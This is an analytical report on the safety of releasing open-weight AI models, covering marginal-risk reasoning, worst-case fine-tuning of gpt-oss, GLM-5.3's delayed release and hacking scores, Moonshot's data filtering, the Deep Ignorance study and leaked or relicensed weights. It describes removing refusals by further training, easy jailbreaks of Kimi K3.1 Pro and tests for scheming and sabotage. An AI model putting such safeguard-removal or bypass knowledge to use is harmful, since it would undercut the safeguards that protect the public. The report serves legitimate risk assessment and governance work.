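- Apollo Research tested for scheming, sabotage and awareness of being under test.

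According to Thinking Machines, none of the testers found abilities that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond that of existing open models, or safeguards meaningfully weaker than those models have. Dividing the work among testers covered more kinds of harm than OpenAI's study did, but it also means that for some subjects the public has only one tester's result, as summarised by the developer.

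For its worst-case test, Thinking Machines trained versions of both models to comply with harmful requests, then repeated the dangerous-capability tests. The altered versions gave no new help with weapons or hacking and remained comparable to other open models. Thinking Machines credits OpenAI with the framework but describes a narrower test that only removed refusals, while OpenAI also trained its model to be better at biology and hacking. In OpenAI's study, removing refusals produced most of the gain on the Free Response evaluation, but further changes produced most of the gain on Tacit Knowledge, so a test that only removes refusals can miss some gains in capability.

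Thinking Machines also published less evidence. Its *Inkling Model Card* (2026) has no scores from the weapons or hacking tests. It does report scores for how the model handles harmful requests, and some are good. On the adversarial part of the FORTRESS benchmark, Inkling scored 78%, compared with 36% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 96% for Anthropic's Fable 5. But these scores mostly measure safeguards that anyone who downloads the model can remove.

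The conclusion is still plausible, because hackers could already get stronger open models when Inkling came out in July 2026. Inkling scored 63.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work at a computer's command line, while GLM-5.2, the model Hugging Face used to analyse its break-in, scored 82.7%.

Thinking Machines calls the finding that a model is no more dangerous than its rivals "important but not sufficient". It also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, or the ease of adapting and running it, would make harmful abilities easier to use. Inkling is much harder to run than gpt-oss-120b, which can run on a single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. Even the compressed version of Inkling needs at least 600 gigabytes. Wallace and colleagues, by contrast, treated test scores as the only factor in marginal risk and listed this as a limitation.

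The company says its approach is not a complete release standard. It has not decided what evidence should justify a wider release, how uncertainty should affect the decision or what should make it stop, and it plans to publish a more detailed framework. It judged Inkling by "material incremental risk" but has not said how many points on which test would count as material.

### The marginal-risk argument

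Both companies relied on the idea that the openness of models should be judged by marginal risk. *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a high-level consensus on this idea. To justify publishing a model on this basis, a developer needs several further premises, some stronger than others.

The premise is that a developer should answer for the difference its release makes, not for everything AI can do. This seems right for a single decision, and Anthropic relied on similar reasoning when it objected to the withdrawal of Fable 5. But models with identical scores can have different effects, because one that runs on cheaper hardware could give many more people the same ability.

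The developer must also assume that attackers can get the alternatives. This is clearly true of open-weight models but less true of hosted ones, because a user has to get past the safeguards each time and the provider can close the account. OpenAI used o3 without refusals to represent what somebody might achieve by tricking a hosted model or splitting a harmful task into parts that look harmless. That is a reasonable upper estimate, but it makes o3 look easier to misuse than it was. A developer whose model beat every open rival but only matched a hosted one would have a weaker case for release.

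Another premise is that test scores reflect a model's ability to do harm. Most of OpenAI's biology tests used harmless questions as stand-ins for dangerous ones, partly because testers could not make real attempts. A model with high scores could be of little use to a terrorist in a real laboratory, and a low score does not rule out that a model could supply the one fact a particular attacker lacked.

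Wallace and colleagues trained only gpt-oss for harm and compared it with Chinese models that had received no such training. They point out that this probably understates how dangerous the Chinese models could be, and so makes gpt-oss look relatively more dangerous than it was. This errs on the side of caution for a release decision, but it also means that nobody had measured the worst case for the baseline models.

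If all of this holds, a small margin is a good reason to release a model. The argument is weakest when many developers use it one after another.

### Six releases of three points each

In a hypothetical case, a reliable test scores a model's ability to help with an attack from 0 to 100. The best open model scores 50, and experts agree that an open model would be too dangerous at 65. Each developer may publish a model if it scores no more than 3 points above the best open model at the time.

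The first release scores 53 and passes, and the next five score 56, 59, 62, 65 and 68. Together, the six releases have added 18 points, and the best open model is now past the danger level, although every developer followed the rule and no reviewer made a mistake. The developers may be six different companies in four countries, so none of them has to feel responsible for more than 3 points.

The allowance in this example is plausible. On the four benchmarks in the table, the altered gpt-oss ranged from 5.3 points behind the best other open model to 7.3 points ahead, with an average lead of just under 2 points. The real tests are also less precise than the imaginary one. When a benchmark has a margin of error of several points, a reviewer could not reliably tell a 3-point increase from no increase.

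The actual baseline has risen a lot. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, OpenAI reported 14.9% for gpt-oss-120b without tools in August 2025. Less than a year later, Thinking Machines reported 29.7% for Inkling and 40.1% for GLM-5.2 on the text questions. The test measures general ability, and the companies may have run it differently, so the scores do not show how much more dangerous open models became. But a model can score about twice as high as gpt-oss-120b and still count as adding nothing material.

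Developers that publish no worst-case test make this problem worse. Each strong model they release raises the baseline, and a careful company can then cite it as the reason its own release adds little. Özcan and colleagues call this kind of comparison "a moving target" and criticise the lack of outside oversight. The comparison is honest, since the other model really is available, but the careful company's test then depends on decisions by companies that may have tested nothing.

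The marginal approach has some merit. Six releases take time, which defenders can use to repair their systems, often with the help of the same models. The total increase in risk may also be smaller than the scores suggest, since benchmark points are not units of harm. And a developer achieves very little by refusing to publish a model that scores 65 when a rival has already released one that scores 68. The total increase is still a reason not to use the marginal test alone.

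### Fixed thresholds and cumulative limits

The simplest remedy is a fixed ceiling. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open releases could gradually reach High or even critical levels without any single large step, and they recommend considering absolute risk as well. OpenAI had such a ceiling, since gpt-oss would have failed if it had reached High, whatever its rivals could do. In the example, a ceiling of 65 stops the fifth release. Thinking Machines has described no ceiling for Inkling, although it acknowledges that its method will have to change as its models near the frontier.

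A threshold works only if the developer does not raise it when the next model comes close. METR complained that OpenAI kept its thresholds secret, which prevents outsiders from seeing whether they have moved. METR would accept regular updates if OpenAI shared the new values with the public or outside reviewers before running the tests that use them.

Another remedy is to limit the total increase. Developers could measure every release against the best open model as of a fixed date and allow, say, 9 points in all. In the example, the first three releases would pass and the fourth would fail, well short of the danger level. But somebody would have to track the total, and the developers would have to agree on the test. Because they would share the 9 points, the rule might favor whoever released first. A company that ignored the agreement could use up all 9 points in one release.

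Both remedies work less well when one developer does not take part, and this seems hard to fix without shared standards. Özcan and colleagues want common thresholds that set stricter conditions for more capable models and, in some cases, limit access to verified users. Until such thresholds exist, a company could at least report each release's increase over both the best current open model and a fixed older one, such as gpt-oss. This would take little effort and would show how the increases add up over successive releases.

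Thinking Machines also suggests that a model it holds back today may become less risky as defences improve. It would widen access in steps, and Z.ai and Moonshot have since tried their own versions of this approach.

A more ambitious approach is to make models more capable without making them more dangerous. Thinking Machines hopes developers can leave some hazardous knowledge out of the training data, particularly in biology, where much of it comes from specific documents. The evidence is mixed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes research in which such filtering made a model more than ten times as resistant to later training on biohazards as methods applied at the end of training did. But OpenAI roughly halved the data from several biology sources for gpt-oss, and the model's biology scores were about what one would expect without the cut. Casper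 and colleagues think the details of the filtering may explain the difference. They also doubt filtering can work as well in cybersecurity, where attacking a system takes much the same knowledge as defending it.

### Methods and tools that do not exist yet

One successful attempt in a worst-case test is enough to show that a model is dangerous, but failed attempts are weaker evidence that it is safe, because someone else may be better at drawing out its abilities. OpenAI describes its hacking scores as likely lower bounds for this reason. "Worst case" means the worst that a particular team could produce with its methods in the time it had.

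A larger study could reduce the known limits of the test. Wallace and colleagues had fairly little specialist data and gave the model simple tools. They also did not consider every kind of attacker. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily for legitimate work and publishes the result, and somebody else then trains it further for harm. The test did not cover this case, though each step is quite ordinary.

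A harder limit is that the researchers could not test gpt-oss with training methods or software that did not exist in August 2025. Better software around the model might reduce its hacking failures, such as poor use of time and clumsy handling of tools, without any change to the weights. OpenAI can repeat the test when a new method appears, but it cannot withdraw gpt-oss if the result is bad.

Cost is also an unreliable barrier. The researchers estimated that an attacker would need about 367 attempts with the altered gpt-oss to solve 75% of the professional hacking challenges. They thought this might be feasible for a rich attacker privately searching public code for flaws, but would probably deter someone who had to stay hidden on a live system. Both judgments depend on the price of computing and the quality of the surrounding tools, which will not stay at their 2025 levels.

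Developers of open-weight models must largely guess how much margin for error to leave, because nobody can measure the effect of an unknown method. On ProtocolQA, the altered gpt-oss scored 11 points below o3 and 26 points below the expert score. The test does not measure how long these seemingly comfortable gaps will last for copies that people already have.

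## How Z.ai and Moonshot delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

A developer cannot take back weights it has published, but it can offer the model as a hosted service first and cancel publication if something alarming turns up. In a staged release, the developer opens access in steps like these and decides before each one whether to proceed.

Two Chinese companies announced models in 2026 and published the weights later. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 and published its weights on August 25. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23 and published its weights on November 4. Both companies were worried about hacking. Z.ai used the interval to run tests and give security specialists early access, while Moonshot had already removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training.

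### GLM-5.3's hacking scores

Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by training GLM-5.2 further. In part of that training, the model practiced finding software flaws in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, calls the resulting cyber capability "emergent" and says it developed faster than the company expected. These accounts are compatible because, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai deliberately rewarded the model for finding flaws but did not intend it to improve as much as it did at exploiting them.

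A flaw is a mistake in a program, and an exploit is code that uses it to do something the program's owner did not allow. A defender can start repairs as soon as somebody finds the flaw, but an attacker usually needs an exploit as well. Z.ai's table of results covers both finding flaws and writing exploits.

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 | Anthropic's model | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: triggering known flaws, % of 1,507 tasks | 84.5 | 80.0 | 83.8 | 83.6 |
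| ExploitBench: building exploits, average % over 41 tasks | 54.4 | 32.2 | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| ExploitGym: attack tasks solved in six hours, out of 869 | 130 | 70 | 247 | 293 |

The model card attributes the Anthropic scores to Fable 5, but eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) attributes them to Mythos 5. Mythos 5 seems more likely because Fable 5's safeguards would probably have blocked many of these tasks.

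GLM-5.3 ranked first on CyberGym, but it led Anthropic's model by only about ten tasks in a single run, so it is safer to treat the three leading models as equal on that test. On the two exploit tests, GLM-5.3 was well behind the American models and well ahead of Kimi K3, which had been the leading open-weight model. Given GLM-5.3's 22-point lead over K3 on ExploitBench, a release rule based on marginal risk would allow its release only if the rule set a very generous margin or counted hosted models as part of the baseline.

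Z.ai did not time the six hours on ExploitGym but calculated them from each model's output, assuming 115 tokens (pieces of words) per second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for K3. This probably means that GLM-5.3 could write almost three times as much as K3 in the same "six hours", so some of its lead may come from speed. However, *GLM-5.3*, an analysis by the Italian technology company noze, concludes from the same footnote that the models had equal token budgets. Z.ai also did not run the American models on this test itself, so their scores come from elsewhere. Still, speed is useful to an attacker too, and Z.ai published enough detail for others to debate the results.

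### Who could use the model first

Ordinary customers could use GLM-5.3 from August 14, before Z.ai released the weights. They reached it on Z.ai's servers through its programming interface, its coding tool or a subscription that started at $18 a month. Z.ai added safeguards meant to refuse malicious requests and still allow defensive testing. It reserved the most sensitive exploit features for vetted security partners working in controlled environments. The widest tier opened with the weights and included anyone with enough hardware to run a model of 753 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights).

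OpenAI and Anthropic also require organisations to register for their most capable hacking models, but they can keep that requirement in place indefinitely. Z.ai's requirement lasted only until it released the weights, after which anyone could get the same file as its partners.

Gabriel Wagner, an AI governance researcher at Concordia AI, told Reuters that he knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified delaying the release of weights on safety grounds. On August 17, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, linked to the GLM-5.3 launch and warned that open-weight models with hacking skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells access to a competing model, but that does not make the argument wrong.

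### A delay without a stated test

Z.ai planned to spend the two weeks on safety evaluations and on strengthening the model's safety and security controls. Stronger controls help a hosted service but do little for published weights, and Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people used or modified them. The evaluations therefore mattered more, since a bad enough result could have persuaded the company to keep the weights private.

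Z.ai had a decision point, fairly strong evidence and complete power to refuse release, since nobody outside the company had the weights. That is most of what a release gate needs, but Z.ai did not state what result would make it refuse. On launch day it promised that the weights would be "publicly available soon in two weeks", according to the research firm SemiAnalysis (2026). The promise was unconditional, so Z.ai had announced the outcome before the evaluations finished.

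Z.ai released the weights three days ahead of schedule. This may mean that the evaluations went well, or that Z.ai had never planned to do much. The model card published with the weights does not show which, because it has no results from the safety evaluation. It does give the hacking scores and describes the test conditions in detail, including which websites the model could reach. It also does not list what changed between August 14 and August 25, so a reader cannot tell whether the published file is the same version the security partners used.

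Z.ai might well have stopped if its testers had found something extraordinary, but cancelling would have been expensive. It had promised the weights to the public and is listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange, where its shares fell by nearly 4% on the day of the announcement. An analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence called its commercial footing "completely unsustainable". A company in that position will face strong pressure to find a reason to go ahead, so it benefits from setting the standard in advance.

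Z.ai could have written such a standard using the tests it already used. For example, it could have promised to hold the weights back if the model, after outside testers trained it further on attacks, scored above 65% on ExploitBench or got through a simulated company network without help. The exact numbers would be debatable, but they would have given the two weeks a purpose that outsiders could check and made a bad result harder to explain away.

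An interval between a model's hosted launch and the release of its weights can be useful when outsiders test the model during that time, as they did with Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3. Moonshot launched K3 as a hosted model on July 16 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. By July 24, the British and American government testers, UK AISI and CAISI, had published a joint study, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Shen (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top US models. Z.ai later listed 32.2% as K3's ExploitBench score, so it probably took the figure from the joint study.

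K3 also never achieved the most severe result on ExploitBench, which is making the target run code the attacker chooses. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the best closed models did this on about 20 of the 41 tasks with their safeguards switched off. K3's result is only partly reassuring, because TechInformed reported that it completed a simulated network attack, which none of the models in OpenAI's gpt-oss study had managed a year earlier. The institutes could not stop Moonshot from publishing K3's weights, but anyone who wanted to object had independent evidence three days before the planned release.

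Artificial Analysis, an outside firm that compares AI models, also tested GLM-5.3. On August 18 it gave the model 60 points on its general intelligence index, level with K3 and a few points behind the best closed models. That score measures how useful the model is at work, so it is weak evidence of hacking ability. The hacking scores in the model card come from Z.ai itself.

### What defenders gained

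On the day it announced GLM-5.3, Z.ai opened a public ledger of 2,436 flaws that its GLM models had found in 269 open-source projects. More than 1,000 were critical or high in severity, and some were in the Linux kernel and widely used Apache software. Z.ai also offered to let open-source maintainers scan their code with a GLM model. This is valuable because many open-source projects have few volunteers and no budget for security reviews.

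However, finding these flaws was a benefit of the model and not of the delay, because Z.ai had found them before the delay began. The delay gave the vetted partners eleven days of access to the full exploit features that the public did not have. During those days, attackers could use GLM-5.3 only through Z.ai's servers, where the company could see their requests and close their accounts.

Eleven days is much more useful to a company that can repair its own website overnight than it is for software on other people's machines. For that software, someone has to confirm the flaw and write, test and publish a fix, and then every user has to install it. The ledger lists about nine flaws per project on average, which is a lot for a volunteer to work through in that time. OpenAI's restricted preview of GPT-5.6 Sol was only two days longer.

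A longer delay would have helped defenders more, but organisations that cannot send their code to a Chinese company's servers, or to anyone's, would have had to wait longer to use GLM-5.3 for defence, because they needed the weights. The July break-in at Hugging Face had already shown the value of a local copy. Z.ai made a similar point when it wrote that an open world "must also have an open shield". That is a fair argument for publishing the weights eventually, but it does not explain why two weeks was the right interval.

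### A security review written into the licence

Z.ai published the GLM-5.3 weights with a condition it had not mentioned at launch. GLM-5.2 had used the MIT licence, a short standard text that lets anyone use, change and sell the software. GLM-5.3's licence follows the MIT text almost word for word but adds a security review for very large companies. *Latest open artifacts (#24)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) quotes the clause in full, and noze read the licence file.

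Under the clause, some companies must pass Z.ai's security review before they use GLM-5.3, or a derivative of it, for any commercial purpose. The clause covers any company that runs a "Model as a Service" business and, together with its affiliates, has had more than $10 billion in total revenue over any twelve consecutive months. A "Model as a Service" business gives outsiders access to run or train the model with meaningful control over the inputs, settings or training data.

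The definition excludes companies that build the model into a particular feature of a finished product, and companies that only pass requests to a model someone else hosts. A bank with $50 billion in revenue that runs GLM-5.3 to check its own code does not appear to need a review, because it does not sell access to models. A large cloud provider would need one, and on a plain reading this applies even if it only uses the model internally, since the requirement covers "any commercial purpose" once a company qualifies.

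The clause lets Z.ai "reasonably" determine the scope and method of the review, but does not specify what the reviewers will examine, how long they may take or whether a company can appeal. Brand and Lambert also point out that the licence does not define "affiliates", although the Chinese version uses a term that Chinese law does define. The missing definition could matter to a small host that belongs to a large group.

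The idea has some merit because large cloud providers serve so many users that their monitoring and filters affect more people than anyone else's. The licence also gives Z.ai some influence over copies on other companies' servers, which developers of open-weight models usually lack. But the clause leaves out every host with less than $10 billion in revenue and everyone who runs the model privately. It also leaves out GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version that Z.ai published under the ordinary MIT licence. By September 2, people had downloaded Flash 441,348 times and the larger model 94,403 times.

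The companies that Z.ai's security review covers already have large security departments and are probably the least worrying hosts. Z.ai may have had commercial reasons as well. Moonshot's licence for K3 requires businesses that sell access to the model to make a separate agreement with it, and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, asks for one above a revenue threshold. A security review that Z.ai designs and conducts could give it similar leverage in negotiations. The review could also put the few American companies it covers in the awkward position of answering to both Z.ai and the US government about the same servers, since US officials have considered making hosts guarantee the security of Chinese models.

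### Moonshot removes hacking material from training

Moonshot tried to change what was in the weights before it published them. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* introduces the model as its most capable open-weight model in the class of about three trillion parameters. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the text the model learned from and from the reinforcement learning environments, in which a model attempts tasks and gets a reward when it succeeds. Moonshot kept the training in general coding.

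Moonshot then compared K3.1 Pro with a similar version that had not gone through this process. On its internal test of finding and exploiting flaws in a controlled environment, the unfiltered version scored 90.5% and K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that K3.1 Pro's predecessor had scored 33%.

Moonshot also gave a reason for the cut that is closer to a release standard than anything Z.ai offered. The company aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". If the frontier includes hosted models, this rule is quite permissive. It would allow the release of an open-weight model far more capable at cyber tasks than any other, as long as some company hosted a stronger one with safeguards that made it harder for attackers to use.

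Nobody outside Moonshot can easily apply the rule either, because the test is internal and outsiders cannot see where other companies' models would score on it. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted at the launch that nobody outside the company could check its figures until the weights were out. Anyone can now test K3.1 Pro, but the unfiltered version that scored 90.5% is still private, so outsiders have to take Moonshot's word for the size of the cut.

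If Moonshot kept the unfiltered version, it also has to protect it, because a thief who published a copy would undo the precaution.

The company may have had its own government in mind. About a week before the launch, China proposed rules that would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict exports of tools that use AI to find vulnerabilities. The draft was still open for public comment. If the final rules cover weights on a public website, a Chinese developer might need government permission before publishing a strong hacking model.

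K3.1 Pro's other protection is its refusal to help with attacks. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) found that the model almost always refused direct requests for such help, but that its refusals were easy to get around. Lasting protection in the published weights has to come from the model never having learned what an attacker would need.

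### What Deep Ignorance tested

The best-documented test of this idea concerns biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text relevant to biological threats. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens. Because the models were otherwise alike, differences between them could be traced to the missing text.

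The filter had two stages. A program first let through every document with fewer than two terms from a list about dangerous biology, which was about 92% of them. A small AI classifier, trained on documents that experts had labelled, could then read the rest and decide which were actually about dangerous biology. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more listed terms, which was 8.4% of the main training data. Filtering with both stages used less than 1% of the computing needed for training, so the extra computing is not much of an obstacle.

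To measure what the models had learned, the researchers used a public set of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as virology, which stand in for dangerous knowledge. The questions were easy to game, since always choosing the longest answer was right 46% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing among four options. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model judged each answer separately and could not compare the options.

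The filtered models scored at about chance on the harder version, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall. But at this stage, filtering was no better overall than circuit breaking, an existing method that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of dangerous topics. Circuit breaking did slightly better on the ordinary multiple-choice questions and slightly worse on the harder version.

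The researchers attacked each model by training it further on 305 million tokens of scientific text about biological threats, in about 10,000 steps, each a small adjustment of the weights. The filtered models still resisted after 10,000 steps, whereas earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred. The filtered models also held up under training on ordinary encyclopaedia articles, which quickly undid circuit breaking.

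### Why missing knowledge is harder to restore

Training a finished model to refuse or forget something usually leaves the knowledge in its weights. O'Brien and colleagues quote earlier research that compares such training to a thin "wrapper" around abilities that have hardly changed. An attacker only has to remove the wrapper, which takes little data because the abilities are still there. OpenAI saw something similar when it removed the refusals from gpt-oss.

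If a model never read about a subject, removing its safeguards won't expose any knowledge of it. The attacker has to teach the model the subject, which requires good text about it. O'Brien and colleagues expect getting that text to be the main obstacle, because the computing is cheap. Their own attack took about 17 hours on two processors, which would cost about $70 to $140 at two to four dollars per processor-hour. Someone able to train for 100 steps could almost certainly train for thousands more. By contrast, the harmless biology questions and documents they used cost more than $200,000 to make. Dangerous material might be even harder to collect, though the researchers acknowledge that nobody yet understands how much effort an attacker would need.

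The researchers also tested resistance only against the attacks they tried, on small, text-only models that had not been trained as chatbots. A better attack might have restored the knowledge sooner, so the result is a lower limit on what a determined person could do, as with OpenAI's worst-case test.

Filtering has another limit that more resistance would not fix. A model can still use facts it never learned in training if they are in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues, with the help of another AI model, wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract, which takes general reading comprehension that the researchers did not want to remove. An attacker can therefore supply much of what a filtered model lacks by connecting it to a search engine or a folder of papers.

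This weakness may matter little when someone could find the right paper with a search engine and read it without the model. The model would add more if it could combine many papers or apply them to a practical problem, which the test did not measure. Circuit breaking made models worse at using a supplied passage, so the two methods together protected against more kinds of attack than either did alone. But none of the models withstood further training combined with a supplied passage.

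The researchers also tried teaching the models false biology, rather than only keeping them ignorant. They had another AI model rewrite the dangerous documents with errors and mixed the altered versions into the last part of training. The filtered models often scored better on the biology questions afterwards, perhaps because the fake documents made them more familiar with the subject and so better at guessing.

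### How much is a cut of 9.5 points worth?

Moonshot's result for K3.1 Pro looks small next to that of *Deep Ignorance*, which is unsurprising. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models from scratch, so the filtered models never saw the removed text. According to Maier, K3.1 Pro appears to be further training on K3's base, so Moonshot may have left out additional hacking material without removing what K3 had already learned. K3 also has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 400 times as many as the models in the biology study.

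How well filtering works also depends on the subject. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, but they do not expect it to prevent general tendencies such as toxic language. Other researchers who filtered toxic text got mixed results. Hacking falls between these cases because it depends on some specialised facts and a lot of ordinary programming skill. Casper and colleagues had already doubted that filtering would work as well in cybersecurity as in biology, and Moonshot's figures support that doubt. The model gained 48 points over the previous one with filtering and would have gained 57.5 without it. It kept about five-sixths of the improvement, probably because it became much better at writing and running code in general.

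The same numbers can also be read more favourably. The unfiltered version failed 9.5% of the tasks and K3.1 Pro failed 19%, so the filtering doubled the failures. If the additional failures were on the hardest tasks, such as chaining several flaws together to take over a machine, the filtering might remove the abilities that matter most to a serious attacker. If they were scattered at random, it would remove almost nothing, because an attacker with a private copy can try as often as the hardware allows. A model that succeeds 81% of the time on every task would succeed 96% of the time with two independent attempts. The two overall scores do not show which case is closer to the truth.

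The cut also applies to defenders. Moonshot argues that open-weight models help more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that nobody else looks at. A hospital that checks its records system with K3.1 Pro gets the weaker version, while a criminal may use another model. GLM-5.3, for example, had been public for two months by then, although its scores cannot be compared directly with those on Moonshot's internal test.

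The 9.5-point gap is a weak control on the release. It did not keep the model near the level of its predecessor, and the claim that it kept the model below the frontier depends on an internal test. It is still more useful than a refusal that a user can remove in minutes, as long as the missing skill is hard to put back. Moonshot could test this by training K3.1 Pro on the material it removed, as O'Brien and colleagues did with biology, and reporting how many steps the model needs to get back to 90.5%. If it needs only a few hundred, the filtering mainly stops people who would not have trained a model anyway. If it needs months of practice in environments that few groups can build, the filtering would be a fairly serious obstacle.

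## What happens to weights after they are copied

Moonshot's filtering helps only if the missing skill is hard to restore, and anyone with enough hardware can now try to restore it. A release review covers one set of weights on one date. Afterwards people copy the weights, compress them, train them further and connect them to better software, so an accurate review in August may not describe the model in use in December.

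### The LLaMA leak of 2023

An early case involved weights that Meta never meant to give to the public. On February 24, 2023, the company announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. According to Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), the company would grant access case by case to researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry, and the licence allowed only noncommercial research. Meta's stated reason was "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse".

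Meta screened the people who asked for the model, but it could do little once one of them had the file. On Friday, March 3, a week after the announcement, somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and the models soon spread through file-sharing networks, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*.

One leaked copy is enough to defeat this kind of gate. If a company approves 1,000 applicants and each independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking the weights, the chance that at least one will is about 63%, even though the company would be right about 99.9% of them on average.

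A Meta spokesperson told CyberScoop that some people had tried to get around the approval process, but that the release strategy still balanced responsibility and openness. Fortune (2023) reported that the company also kept its practice of open research. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution said the model was still fairly closed to the general public but was now available to "every malicious actor that seeks it out". The restrictions still constrained the people least likely to misuse the model. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, Stanford researchers who had trained LLaMA further to make a model called Alpaca held back their own weights while they discussed the matter with Meta.

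In June, US Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley (2023) wrote to Meta to ask what risk assessment it had done before the leak and how it was tracking the copies. They thought Meta should have expected the weights to spread. LLaMA was weak by today's standards, and the senators worried mainly about spam, fraud and malware, so the limited harm from its leak is weak evidence that a leak of a stronger model would do little harm.

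The French company Mistral later had a similar leak. VentureBeat reported that its chief executive confirmed that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked a compressed copy of an older model. The copy carried a watermark, which may help a company recognise its own model but does not stop anyone from downloading it. Z.ai's security partners used GLM-5.3 in controlled environments before the public release, which was safer if they never held the weights.

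### How use restrictions disappear from derivatives

Developers who publish weights openly often attach conditions to them, such as a ban on using the model for malware or surveillance. These conditions are in a licence or on a web page, not in the weights, so anyone who trains the model further and uploads the result has to state them again.

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, collected the records of 2,142,823 public model repositories on Hugging Face in October 2025. They used tags, descriptions and names to infer which models came from which, and found 1,033,781 links between a parent model and a model derived from it. Some derived models were further-trained versions of their parents, while others were compressed copies or mergers of several models.

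The researchers then wrote a program that searches licence texts for restrictions on harmful uses. They checked it against 200 licences that a person and an AI model had labelled. The program found 91% of the restrictions, and 96% of those it reported were real. The researchers followed 133,812 descendants of 1,916 original models with restrictions, for up to ten steps. A further-trained version of an original model is one step away, and a compressed copy of that version is two steps away.

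The share of descendants that still showed a restriction halved every 1.31 steps. At that rate, about 59% would still show a restriction after one step, 35% after two and 20% after three. The Llama, Mistral and Qwen families followed broadly the same pattern.

Xu and colleagues also calculated the share of descendants for which the public record is enough to settle whether restrictions apply. It was 38% after one step, rose above half at some points between the second and fourth steps, then fell to 26% at the sixth and 9% at the seventh. They call the seventh step the "governance horizon" because beyond it nobody can settle the question for at least 80% of models. The first-step result probably matters more, since most derivatives are only a few steps from an original model.

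Much of the loss of licence restrictions comes from missing information, such as when an uploader states no licence. People seem to replace a restrictive licence with a permissive one less often. Among merged models with at least one restricted parent, 6.6% had a permissive licence when the parents' terms conflicted, compared with 4.5% when all the parents were restricted.

Ordinary software loses restrictions too, but less completely. Xu and colleagues studied PyPI, the main public collection of Python software, and rated the strictness of each package's licence from 0 to 1. Packages that depended directly on a strictly licensed one averaged 0.53, and the average settled between 0.30 and 0.42 from the third to the fifth step along the chain of dependencies. The researchers attribute this to the machine-readable list of dependencies that each package carries. The comparison is loose, because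 a program that uses a package is not an altered copy of it, and the two measures differ.

Hugging Face could require uploaders to state a licence. In the researchers' simulation, enforcing this rule for half of the models with missing information extended the horizon from seven steps to about 8.5, and enforcing it for three-quarters of them extended it to about 20. A weaker rule, under which a model inherits its parent's terms, barely changed the horizon at half enforcement because many models have no ancestor with a clear licence.

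The study measures what the public can see on one platform at one time. A restriction may still be legally binding after its text disappears. Even a restriction that everybody can read may be impossible to enforce, and *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, a 2026 position paper, reports substantial doubts in earlier research about whether acceptable-use policies work in practice. Still, the findings point to a weakness in Z.ai's licence clause, which requires some large hosts to pass a security review even if they use only a derivative of GLM-5.3. A host could download a derivative three steps removed from the original, whose page has no licence, and never learn that the clause exists.

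A criminal is unlikely to care about the licence, and the safeguards inside the weights do not last long. Tech Against Terrorism, a British nonprofit, tested more than 130 models on requests that a terrorist might make. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 out of 100 for refusing them, and a public version without safeguards scored about 3, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. Versions of popular models without safeguards appear online less than three days after release. The test measured whether a model answered, not whether anyone could carry out its advice, and the group found almost no evidence that terrorists were using these models.

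### What further training added to GLM-5.2

Further training can quickly give a model new abilities. Z.ai released its last two large models, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, in June and August 2026. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, says both use the same base model and attributes all of GLM-5.3's gains over GLM-5.2 to further training.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: triggering known flaws, % | 77.2 | 84.5 |
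| ExploitBench: building exploits, average % | 24.4 | 54.4 |
| ExploitGym: attack tasks solved in six hours, out of 869 | 39 | 130 |
| Terminal Bench 3.0: work at a computer's command line, % | 4.6 | 28.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools, % | 54.7 | 62.5 |

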